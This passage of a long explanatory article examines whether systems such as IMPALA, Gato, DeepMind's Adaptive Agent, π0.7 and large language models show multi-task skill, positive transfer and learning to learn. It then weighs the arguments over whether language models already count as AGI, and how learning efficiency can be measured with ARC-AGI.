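| Pick out an object from a written description | 83% | 152% (counted as 100%) |
| Carry out a random written instruction | −17% | 28% |
| Laser tag, three opponents, large arena | 1% | 23% |
| Laser tag, three opponents, small arena | 61% | 36% |
| Forage on a large map that never changes | 94% | 29% |

The multi-task agent won all four language tasks and three of the four laser-tag tasks. In those three games, the experts had done no better than random play. An agent that can't yet aim or move well hardly ever hits an opponent, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. An agent that has learned to move around in other tasks has a better chance of an early success. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) make the more general point that sharing what a network learns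 across tasks can be vital for getting started when rewards are rare. The expert did better on the fourth laser-tag task, where the map never changes. It could memorise that one map, while the multi-task agent probably had too many other things to learn. Some of these differences may be due to tuning.

This experiment couldn't show whether IMPALA had learned to learn, because Espeholt and colleagues trained the agent on every kind of task they tested and didn't measure how quickly the trained agent could learn a new one. The closest they came to held-out tasks was using separate test versions of two of the 30 tasks. The multi-task agent did worse than the experts on both, scoring 5.8 against 9.0 on one and 11.0 against 15.6 on the other.

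### Atari games and interference between tasks

Espeholt and colleagues also trained a single agent on 57 Atari games, which differ far more from one another in appearance and rules. The experts did much better here, with a mean human-normalised score of 957.6% compared with 176.9% for the multi-task agent. These scores were not capped, so a few games where agents score many times what a person does can dominate the mean, and the median is more informative. The multi-task agent's median was 59.7%, so it scored below 60% of the human reference on half the games. Single-game experts trained with another method, Reactor, had a median of 187%.

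Both IMPALA versions saw 200 million frames of each game, but only the multi-task agent had population-based tuning, which if anything gave it an advantage. In Breakout, it scored 36 points and the expert 787. There were exceptions, much as in laser tag. The experts scored nothing in Freeway and Enduro, while the multi-task agent scored 21 and 971. Transfer may have helped it find the first rewards, though the difference in tuning could also be responsible.

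A few months later, Hessel and colleagues showed that much of the interference came from differences in the scale of rewards between games. A learner changes its weights more in response to large rewards than to small ones. In Crazy Climber, the average total reward the agent had to predict rose above 2,500, while in Bowling it never exceeded 15, so a network that trains on both will mostly learn Crazy Climber. Researchers often limit the problem by clipping large rewards, but that encourages an agent to collect frequent rewards instead of valuable ones, and games with frequent rewards still have more influence than games with rare ones.

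PopArt, the method added to IMPALA, keeps a running average μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of the total reward G in each task i. The agent learns from (G − μ_i)/σ_i instead of G, so a good result in Bowling counts as much as a good result in Crazy Climber. Whenever μ_i or σ_i changes, PopArt also rescales the last layer of the network so that the network's predictions stay the same.

With clipped rewards, PopArt raised IMPALA's median score on the 57 Atari games from 59.7% to 110.7%. Without clipping, plain IMPALA learned almost nothing on at least half the games, and PopArt raised the median from 0.3% to 107.0%. PopArt gives the network a separate reward prediction for each task, so Hessel and colleagues tested whether these extra outputs could explain the gain. An agent with the extra outputs but no rescaling did slightly worse than plain IMPALA.

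On DMLab-30, the researchers found that some tasks were impossible with the controls DeepMind had given the agent. A few tests borrowed from psychology, for example, require it to look up or down. This is probably why the experts and the multi-task agent had both scored zero on two of those tests. Adding the missing controls raised IMPALA's score by about nine points, to 58.4%, far more than the two points gained from multi-task training. PopArt then raised it to 72.8%.

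PopArt greatly reduced interference, but this isn't the same as positive transfer. Hessel and colleagues compared their agent with other multi-task agents, and with 57 experts trained by an older and weaker method on the same total amount of play. To show transfer, they would have had to compare their agent with experts trained by the same method.

### Gato: fine-tuning on held-out tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) directly tested transfer to held-out tasks. DeepMind's agent, Gato, a network with 1.2 billion weights, turns words, pieces of images, button presses and joint movements into a single kind of sequence and learns to predict the next item, much as a language model does. It learned to act by imitating recordings of specialist agents, with no reinforcement learning of its own. With the same weights, it could caption photographs, hold a rudimentary conversation,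 play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of its 604 control tasks, Gato scored over half as much as the specialist it had imitated, with random play counting as zero.

Gato's multi-task learning is impressive, but it did worse on Atari than a network of the same size trained only on Atari. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 games, while the Atari-only network beat it on 44. The researchers had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, and they suggest that a larger version might do better.

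For the transfer experiments, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data. They would have liked Gato to learn each new task from a demonstration in its input, but it could take in only 1,024 items at a time, too few for a useful demonstration. Instead they fine-tuned a smaller version, with 364 million weights, on a limited number of demonstrations. They compared three kinds of pretraining with starting from random weights:

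| Held-out task | Pretrained on everything | Pretrained on the same family of tasks | Pretrained on images and text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart (simulated) | Best result | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembly with a robot arm (simulated) | Best result | Close second | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collect apples in a 3D world | Near the maximum | Near the maximum | Some benefit |
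| Atari boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

Pretraining on images and text helped only in the apple task, where the agent sees fairly natural-looking scenes. In the first two tasks, the agent receives numbers such as joint positions instead of pictures, and this pretraining was useless for one and harmful for the other. Most surprisingly, the network that started from random weights seemed to do better at boxing than any of the pretrained ones, even though Gato's training data included dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect that boxing looks too different from everything else in the data.

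Transfer was much stronger on the real robot arm. All the earlier recordings showed the arm stacking a red block on a blue one. The researchers collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours, and fine-tuned the full-size Gato on them together with some simulated examples. It succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. This is clear positive transfer, but the new task is very close to the old one.

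The first two rows of the table come close to testing learning to learn, because the network trained on the widest range of tasks adapted best. But that network was also trained on more data, including more data of useful kinds, so it could have transferred what it had already learned without getting better at learning. A proper test would have varied the number of tasks while keeping the total amount of data fixed.

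*RoboCat* (2023) describes a successor for robot arms that trained on 240 tasks and then adapted to 13 more, using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for the real-world tasks. After learning a new task, it could practise and produce recordings that helped train the next version. This process builds up a stock of skills. It would also be evidence of learning to learn if later versions needed fewer demonstrations than earlier ones.

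### The Adaptive Agent: new tasks without new weights

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, the strongest case for learning to learn among these systems. The agent acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world whose rules a program can vary to produce more than 10^40 different tasks. The earlier agents in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) could already handle many XLand tasks that they hadn't trained on. The 2023 experiments measured whether an agent improved at a new task as it practised.

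Under a typical XLand rule, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and other objects appear in their place. The agent may not know the rule in advance, so it has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory of what happened.

The training method is a much larger version of RL², which trains a network's memory to do the learning. Bauer and colleagues made three main changes:

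- They replaced the simple recurrent memory with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can look back at individual past moments. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in this world.
- They added an automatic curriculum that picks tasks a little beyond what the agent can already do. It clearly beat picking tasks at random.
- They started the training of large networks by having them copy a smaller trained one. Without this, a network with 265 million weights in its Transformer did worse than one with 23 million.

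The agent improved with practice on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks, even though its weights were frozen. The researchers then wrote 30 more tasks by hand and gave them to the agent and to human players. Over repeated attempts, the agent's median score rose about as fast as the human players', and perhaps faster over the first few. Some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing rates of improvement is fairer than comparing the scores themselves.

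Training on a larger pool of tasks also appears to have made the agent a better learner. Networks of the same size did better on held-out tasks when trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger network. This comes close to meeting a definition based on learning to learn, at least in XLand.

The agent's limits mostly come from XLand itself. The hand-written tasks were new, but they used the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks. One of them requires using an object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever happens in XLand. People could solve it, but the agent couldn't. When Bauer and colleagues showed the agent human demonstrations of various tasks, some helped remarkably, but they couldn't make up for what was missing from its training. Baxter's theorem guarantees nothing about tasks from outside XLand.

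The agent's acquired learning method also depends on how it trained. An agent that had practised each training task at most six times stopped improving after about 13 attempts at a new one. Allowing up to 24 attempts per training task, with a longer memory, largely fixed this. The agent starts each new task with an empty memory, so it doesn't accumulate skills or learn continually in the usual sense.

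Training such a fast learner also took an enormous amount of experience. The single-player version trained for 100 billion steps. Even if each step is only one frame, that is more than a century of continuous play at 30 frames a second. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should need less experience than a person. Anyone who agrees will not be impressed by how quickly the agent learns after all that training.

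### Transfer between robot bodies

Hoppmann and Scholz point out that meta-learning research usually assumes that all tasks present their information in the same form. Every XLand task meets this condition, but tasks on different robots don't, because robots differ in their cameras, joints, grippers and number of arms. A command that closes one robot's hand may not work on another. Transfer between robot bodies is therefore a harder test than transfer between two games with the same controls. It would also be very useful, because the internet has far less data pairing robot observations with motor commands than it has text and pictures.

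Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration that began publishing in 2023, pooled recordings from many types of robot. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), RT-1-X, a model trained on the pooled data, beat the original method in four of five settings where a robot had little data of its own. Where data was plentiful, it didn't beat RT-1, a similar model trained for the particular robot. Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern in transfer from English to code.

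The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported a more striking result in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 5 billion weights on recordings from many robots, including failed attempts, as well as on videos of people and other material from the internet. They labelled each recording with details such as its speed, its quality and any mistakes. With these labels, the model kept improving as they added lower-quality recordings, which could otherwise make it worse.

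To test transfer, they had the model fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. They had no laundry recordings from those arms, and most of their folding data came from a smaller, lighter two-armed robot. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who controlled the arms remotely and had also never folded shirts with them, succeeded 80.6% of the time. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished folds, the operators scored 90.9% and the model scored 85.6%.

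The model adapted its movements to the larger robot rather than replaying those from the smaller one. On the smaller robot, operators often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the large arms, the model reached straight down, which suits them better. In another test, it had to put a shirt in a bag with a single arm, although its training data for the job came from a robot that held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other. Two predecessors from 2025, π0.5 and π0.6, could transfer some skills between bodies. But π0.5 did very poorly when the difference in size was large, and π0.7 did much better than both when the number of arms changed too.

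Ai and colleagues also tried jobs for which they had collected no robot data. The model could do some short ones immediately, such as scooping rice into a cooker. It couldn't do longer ones, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, from a single instruction, but it could if a person talked it through each step. The researchers could then use those spoken instructions to train a second model to give the steps, so that the robot needs no human help. Performance on new tasks fell substantially when they removed the most varied part of the training data. They admit that with so much training data it is hard to tell how new a task is.

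None of this measures learning to learn, because a model that folds shirts at the first attempt is applying what it already knew.

A success rate can also hide work that people did. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) lists what engineers often still have to do for each new body: match the model's outputs to the robot's controls, calibrate it, adjust how it grips and pushes, and make sure it stops safely when something goes wrong. Domae, Shirai and colleagues sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the main work that remained on a new robot. They placed none under safety and recovery, and they take this as a sign that the field has hardly begun to study that problem.

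Laboratories can also make transfer look easier by choosing similar robots. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) concludes that efforts to standardise robot hardware leave the difficulties "evaded rather than solved". That criticism applies less to the shirt-folding test, because the two robots differed in size, weight and reach.

### Which systems have shown what

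The 2018 wording sets such a low bar that IMPALA, Gato and π0.7 would all count as AGI. If the definition required learning to learn, only the Adaptive Agent would qualify, and nobody would call it general outside XLand. Even the Adaptive Agent fails Peter Voss's stricter condition, that a system should keep improving its own ability to learn, because how it learns is fixed once training ends.

| System | Multi-task skill | Positive transfer | Learning to learn |
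|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA (2018) | 30 tasks at 49% of human level on average; 57 Atari games at a median of 60% | About 2 points on DMLab-30, like for like; negative on average on Atari | Not tested |
| IMPALA with PopArt (2018) | 30 tasks at 73%; 57 Atari games at a median of 111% | Much less interference, but no comparison with matching experts | Not tested |
| Gato (2022) | Over half of expert level on more than 450 of 604 tasks | On three of four held-out tasks, and strongly in block stacking | No clear test |
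| Adaptive Agent (2023) | A vast range of tasks in one simulated world | Yes, within that world | Yes, within that world |
| RT-1-X (2023) | Tasks on several types of robot | Mainly for robots with little data of their own | Not tested |
| π0.7 (2026) | Many household tasks on several types of robot | Yes, including to a robot with no data for the task | Not tested |

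## Do large language models learn to learn?

A large language model can learn a small task from a few examples in its input without changing its weights, much as the Adaptive Agent can learn a new task in XLand. In that sense, language models have learned to learn. The extent of this ability is harder to establish, because a model that seems to be learning a new task is sometimes recognizing one from its training text. The model also loses what it learned this way when the input is gone, unless something outside the weights stores it.

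### How predicting words can teach a model to adapt

In pretraining, a language model only has to predict the next word, but many texts contain a smaller task that repeats, such as a phrasebook, a page of sums or a list of countries and their capitals. Partway down a list of English words with their French translations, a network that uses the earlier lines will predict the next word better than one that ignores them. Training therefore favours weights that let the network adapt its predictions to the text so far. These practice tasks are already in the text, whereas RL² had to generate mazes for its agent to practise on.

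Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this ability in-context learning and tested it in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. A prompt for one of their simpler tests, removing stray symbols from a word, would look something like this:

```
ta.b!le = table
w/in.do!w = window
c!ar/p.et =
```

The model continues the text, and if it has picked up the pattern, it will write "carpet". The prompt is called few-shot because it includes a few worked examples. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, but also tested it with one example and with only an instruction.

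They described this as meta-learning because it has an inner and an outer loop, like MAML and RL². In the outer loop, pretraining slowly adjusts the weights over a vast amount of text, and in the inner loop, the trained network reads a single prompt. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the two loops can learn in quite different ways, and that a problem can be new to the inner loop but not to the outer one. For instance, a made-up word may appear for the first time in a prompt, although the training text probably had thousands of passages in which a writer defines a word and then uses it.

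GPT-3 answered more TriviaQA quiz questions correctly when it was given examples: 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more. The answer to one quiz question contains no information about the answer to the next, so the examples probably helped by showing what form an answer should take, or by making it easier to retrieve facts already in the weights.

Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with network size than scores without examples did. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models may therefore be better meta-learners. As with Gato, though, the comparison didn't test whether experience of more tasks improves learning. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues said they use "meta-learning" both for learning a task from scratch and for recognising one from training. Hoppmann and Scholz still think that, without more precise definitions and measures,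 it is difficult to assess whether the abilities of large models are genuine meta-learning.

### Three accounts of the mechanism

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes three lines of research on how in-context learning works. In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed that a model in effect does Bayesian inference. It treats the prompt as evidence about which of many possible tasks is the right one, and weights its answers accordingly:

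p(answer | prompt) = Σ_k p(answer | task k, question) × p(task k | examples)

Suppose the first example in a prompt turns 2 into 4. The task could be doubling, adding two or squaring. If the second example turns 3 into 6, only doubling still fits, so the answer for 5 should be 10. All three tasks were already in the model's weights, and the examples only changed how probable each one was.

A second account is about particular parts of the network, called induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues identified in 2021. They use attention, the operation that lets a Transformer look back at earlier positions in its input. The simplest version needs two layers:

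1. In the first layer, each position stores a record of the item just before it.
2. In the second layer, the network takes the current item, finds the earlier positions whose stored record matches it, and predicts whatever stands at those positions.

If a story mentions "Gigamuru music" and the word "Gigamuru" comes up again, this circuit will predict "music", even though "Gigamuru" is an invented word. It can also estimate probabilities. If B has followed A three times and C has followed A once, it gives B a probability of 75% the next time A appears.

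The third account is that a Transformer can run a standard learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, while it reads the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues showed that this is possible. The simplest case is a task where the answer y is a weighted sum of the inputs, y = w·x, and the learner has to find w from examples (x_i, y_i). Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

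w = η Σ_i y_i x_i

where η is the size of the step. The prediction for a new input x is then

w·x = η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)

After one step of learning from examples, the predicted answer for a new input can be a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. A simplified form of attention computes this sum, so one Transformer layer can carry out the step without changing the model's weights. This shows that a Transformer could learn this way, but it isn't evidence that large language models do.

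The three accounts are compatible, because the Bayesian one describes which answers a model gives and the other two describe how a network might compute them. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also addresses when in training a strategy appears. It treats in-context learning as the best adaptation to the training data that limited computation allows. This assumption predicts a small model's behaviour throughout training quite well, without access to its weights.

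### Recognising a task or learning a new one

In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues tested language models on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, using prompts whose examples had random labels instead of the correct ones. Accuracy hardly fell. A model that was learning the rule from the examples should have done much worse, so the examples seem mostly to have indicated the kind of task.

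*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a harder test, in which the example labels are consistently reversed. Small models mostly kept calling good reviews positive, but large models could follow the reversed labels. Large models could also sort reviews under meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which requires inferring the rule from the examples. This is learning, though perhaps not very much, because the model had presumably encountered the difference between good and bad reviews many times in training and only had to learn new names for the two groups.

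Brown and colleagues had expected a mixture of this kind. They thought GPT-3 must have learned translation during pretraining, but that it probably learned to unscramble words or use invented ones on the spot. When they defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, it wrote a sentence about two people who "screeghed" at each other. The word was new to GPT-3, but it had already learned how to form the past tense. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, favored recognition. They proved that if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from examples, mostly by identifying which task it is.

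To separate recognition from learning properly, researchers need to know every task that a network has trained on, which is practically impossible with text from the web. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, therefore used artificial sequences of ten symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. Each task is a different table of these probabilities. They trained small two-layer Transformers on different numbers of tasks and then tested them on new ones:

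- With few training tasks, the network memorised the tables. It worked out which known table had produced a sequence, and it failed on sequences from new tables.
- With many training tasks, it developed an induction head, which keeps count of which symbol follows which in the sequence itself. This worked just as well on new tables.
- With an intermediate number, it learned the general method first and then lost it as it memorised the training tasks.

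When recognition works, it needs a shorter sequence than learning from scratch does. Gibson and colleagues found evidence of a second threshold, above which the network can't reliably store so many tables, so it keeps using the general method indefinitely.

This experiment meets the strict definition of meta-learning on a very small scale. The network and the training method stay the same, and the network becomes able to learn new tasks only after training on enough others. But as in XLand, the new tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks.

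*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in kernel regression, a much simpler method than a Transformer. As the amount of data grows, a learner with 16 training tasks first fits their average, then comes close to a solution that works on new tasks, and finally memorises the 16, which is the best possible solution to the problem it was given. A learner trained on a few tasks may therefore generalise only because it hasn't yet fully learned them.

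Training text from the web presumably contains far more kinds of task than any model could memorise separately, which should favour general methods. The distribution of tasks also matters, because some are extremely common and most are rare. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) reports that giving more weight to rare and extreme tasks makes a model better at selecting the right task in unfamiliar conditions, but worse at generalising, especially from few examples. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), which examined language models themselves, found that in-context learning goes beyond memorised text but doesn't amount to a separate symbolic algorithm that would work whatever the content.

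In February 2026, models were still far from being able to learn whatever a prompt contains. *CL-bench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,899 tasks that models can do only by learning from the material supplied with each task. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. That figure probably understates how well models learn. *From Context to Skills* (2026), which works on tasks of this type, counts a task as solved only if the answer passes every check, and CL-bench has about 17 checks per task. If the checks were independent, a model that passed each one 92% of the time would still solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Several newer models have come out since.

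Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that models with public weights encoded new meanings defined in a prompt but struggled to use them in a task. Even the strongest commercial reasoning models they tested couldn't reliably use new patterns from the prompt.

### Does training on mathematics help with other subjects?

Many developers now train language models further with reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the reward depends on whether the final answer is right. This training is a convenient way to study positive transfer, because it covers a single subject and researchers can test the model on others.

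Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on the same mathematics problems. Each copy learned either by reinforcement learning or by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, the score on a programming test rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, and the average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. After imitation, the average on those four tests fell to 29.0% or lower.

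Huan and colleagues summarised this with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other subjects by the average relative gain on mathematics:

index = 100 × (average of (new − old)/old on other tests) / (average of (new − old)/old on mathematics tests)

For reasoning tests outside mathematics, the index was about 80 after reinforcement learning. Most of this came from a single planning test, ACPBench, where the recorded score rose from 10.7% before training to 65.4% after. A later study of the same model measured 54.3% before training, which would reduce the index to about 14. Both values are positive, but the size of the index depends heavily on how one tests a model that hasn't yet learned to follow a question's format.

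The later study was by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used 48,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B and a Google model, Gemma-3-12B, by reinforcement learning. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Here are some of their results, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
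|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Part of the difference may be that Gemma had already been trained to answer users and this version of Qwen hadn't, so Qwen had more to gain from simply learning to give a clear answer.

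Cheng and colleagues explain transfer by which strategies training favours. Suppose a model uses strategy A on 50% of its attempts, B on 30% and C on 20%. Mathematics training rewards A and B, and C drops out. If a new task needs B, the model now uses it on 30/80 = 37.5% of attempts, so its score rises. If the task needs C, the score falls to zero, though the model sometimes succeeded before. The same training can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's if the two started with different mixes of strategies.

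Some of their measurements support this. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, but the original might have produced it in a larger sample. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the trained Qwen solved 83% of a set of competition problems at least once, compared with 90% for the original, although training had doubled its success rate on a single attempt. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which was very hard for the original, training raised both success rates. In most cases, reinforcement learning seems to have changed which methods the model tended to use. This can produce positive transfer without making the model any better at learning.

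Transfer also depends on the subjects. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. These models had different training recipes, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, one each on mathematics, programming and knowledge-based questions. Training on mathematics or programming improved performance in the other, but not in law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-based questions improved performance in both mathematics and programming.

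Transfer within a subject is more dependable. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports gains of 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra on kinds of problems that were not in the training set. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) extended the training to six subjects, including logic and science, and found that conclusions drawn from one subject often do not hold in another.

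All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and leading developers train on many subjects at once. The results are still awkward for the 2018 definition of AGI, which required positive transfer, because the same model can pass or fail it depending on which pair of subjects the tester picks.

### Were language models already AGI in 2023?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig made the best-known case that large language models were already AGI. They compared ChatGPT and its rivals to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but was the first that people could program for practically any purpose. They argued that language models likewise had many flaws but had already achieved generality in the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the languages they could use, and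 the kinds of input they could handle.

Their argument depends most on in-context learning. In their view, a system trained on many tasks is still narrow, because it can do only what its engineers had in mind. In-context learning extends the range of tasks to "anything that can be described". By this standard, GPT-3 arguably counts as general, but IMPALA and Gato don't. Agüera y Arcas restated the case to Musser in 2026. He called language an "AGI-complete" task, because predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it can also do an open-ended range of other things.

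Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a *Nature* commentary, arguing that by reasonable standards generally intelligent systems already exist, as reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay within days, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Their essay had discussed his view that neural networks also need machinery for manipulating symbols.

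The weak point in their argument is the claim that models do things they weren't trained to do. GPT-3's training text included French, English and passages that paired the two, so learning to predict the next word partly trained it to translate, even though its engineers didn't have this in mind. The experiments with reversed and meaningless labels are better evidence, since the model can't have seen those particular rules before. They show that models can learn small new things, but not that they can do whatever someone can describe. GPT-3 did little better than guessing when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, a task that can be described in one line.

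The essay therefore makes a good case that language models were general in breadth, and a weaker one that they were general learners. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig might reply that they meant generality as a matter of degree, since they think of general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions. But someone who defines general intelligence by learning can accept the scorecard and still say that the 2023 models scored low on learning, the dimension that matters under that definition.

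Joscha Bach objects to how much text large language models needed for training, and he told Musser that they also use vast computing power on even simple queries. Brown and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that GPT-3 saw far more text in pretraining than a person sees in a lifetime. Once pretrained, however, it could use a new word after one definition. Whether it learns efficiently therefore depends on whether the pretraining counts. Brown and colleagues pointed out that the same problem arises with people, because it isn't clear what people learn from scratch and what they adapt from earlier experience.

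Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would probably class Bach's objection as "prescriptive", their term for a demand that an AGI be built in a certain way. They think a system that passes a good enough test should count as an AGI. This argument works against someone who insists on symbols or biology, but less well against Bach, because a test can measure how much data a system needs. However, his standard is so high that people wouldn't meet it either.

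Musser's article also reports a complaint from Ben Goertzel, who had used GPT-6 Astra. He found that it worked faster than he could but lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't have done himself. This is one user's impression, and his test is demanding, since a person who could do everything an experienced researcher can would certainly count as intelligent. The article also lists limits on learning among the failings of current models. The most obvious is that a model with frozen weights can't keep what it learns from a prompt.

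### Does learning have to last?

If a language model learns to translate an invented language from a grammar in a long prompt, it will be unable to translate that language in a new conversation without the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context learning a "static form" of meta-learning because the examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights.

It's not obvious that a lack of lasting memory disqualifies a large language model. A person who could master any board game in an afternoon but forgot it overnight would still be a remarkably quick learner. But that person could never become a doctor, because medicine takes years to learn and later skills build on earlier ones. Definitions that measure how quickly a system learns a new task don't require lasting memory. Roger Schank's definition, "getting better over time", does, and so does Peter Voss's requirement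 that a system improve its own cognitive ability.

One way to make learning last is to keep training the weights, but this risks catastrophic forgetting. Cheng and colleagues also trained their models by imitation on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions. Qwen's score on one mathematics competition rose from 14.3% to 63.0%, but its programming score fell from 29.4% to 18.8% and its score on one science test fell from 42.2% to zero. A score of exactly zero suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form rather than lost all its knowledge of science, but either way it would not help someone who needed the answers.

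Reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation. Huan and colleagues found that it changed the network's internal activity and choice of words less. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that imitation strengthens only the demonstrated strategy, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that leads to a right answer, and so leaves more of the original model intact. Reinforcement learning still causes some forgetting, as the declines in their table show. It also needs a reliable way to check answers, which a model learning a company's procedures on the job may not have.

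The other way is to leave the weights unchanged and store what the model has learned elsewhere. In *From Context to Skills*, one copy of a model sets challenges about an unfamiliar document and a second copy tries to meet them, with no person marking the answers. Each copy keeps a short file of written advice. The second copy's file then goes at the start of the prompt whenever a model has to answer questions about that document.

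Saved internal state is another form of storage. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the model's access to its earlier reasoning. However, this is memory within a single test, and it doesn't show that anything would carry over to later tasks.

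People disagree about whether notes and saved state count as learning mainly because they draw the boundary of the system in different places. The network alone learns nothing when it writes a file, but the network and the file together do better after experience, which is all that Tom Mitchell's definition of learning requires. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning broadly, as any ability of a model to adapt to and learn from its context, whatever its design. By that definition, a model learns from its old notes again each time it reads them, and only the file lasts. People also rely on notebooks, and few would say that an engineer who looks up a formula has learned nothing.

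It seems reasonable to count notes as learning if the system writes them itself and does better later because of them. If a person writes the notes, much of the learning is that person's. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), the independent researcher Boris Kriuk takes a stricter view of human help, arguing that choosing a prompt or deciding what a model should retrieve amounts to tuning it by hand, so the human has been "moved, not removed".

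Notes have limits. They take up room in the prompt, and they can hold only what someone can put into words, which is hard to imagine doing for a surgeon's skill. A model may also fail to use them. Lepori and colleagues found that the models they tested could take in new meanings from a prompt without being able to apply them.

Even a system that keeps good notes may only be accumulating content. Notes on one program's error codes help with that program, but advice to change one thing at a time might help with any program. Researchers could test whether a system with notes has learned to learn by giving it a long series of unfamiliar jobs, clearing its prompt but keeping its files between jobs. They would also give each job to a fresh copy without files. If the system with files needs fewer and fewer attempts relative to the fresh copy, even on jobs that share little content with earlier ones,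 it is getting better at learning while its weights stay frozen.

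## Can the efficiency of learning new skills be scored?

Counting attempts can show whether a system is getting better at learning, but it doesn't fairly compare systems that started with different knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed a formula that accounts for this difference. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a real system, so Chollet and others have built three puzzle tests, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3, that approximate parts of it. The latest counts the moves a system needs to work out and win an unfamiliar game. The best language models scored below 1% in March 2026 and 100% in November. They now need fewer moves than a typical person, but the score doesn't account for what they learned before the test.

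### Skill and intelligence

Chollet distinguishes skill, which learning produces, from intelligence, which is how efficiently a system acquires skill. In people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must have been able to learn it, and could presumably have learned many other things. But a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers.

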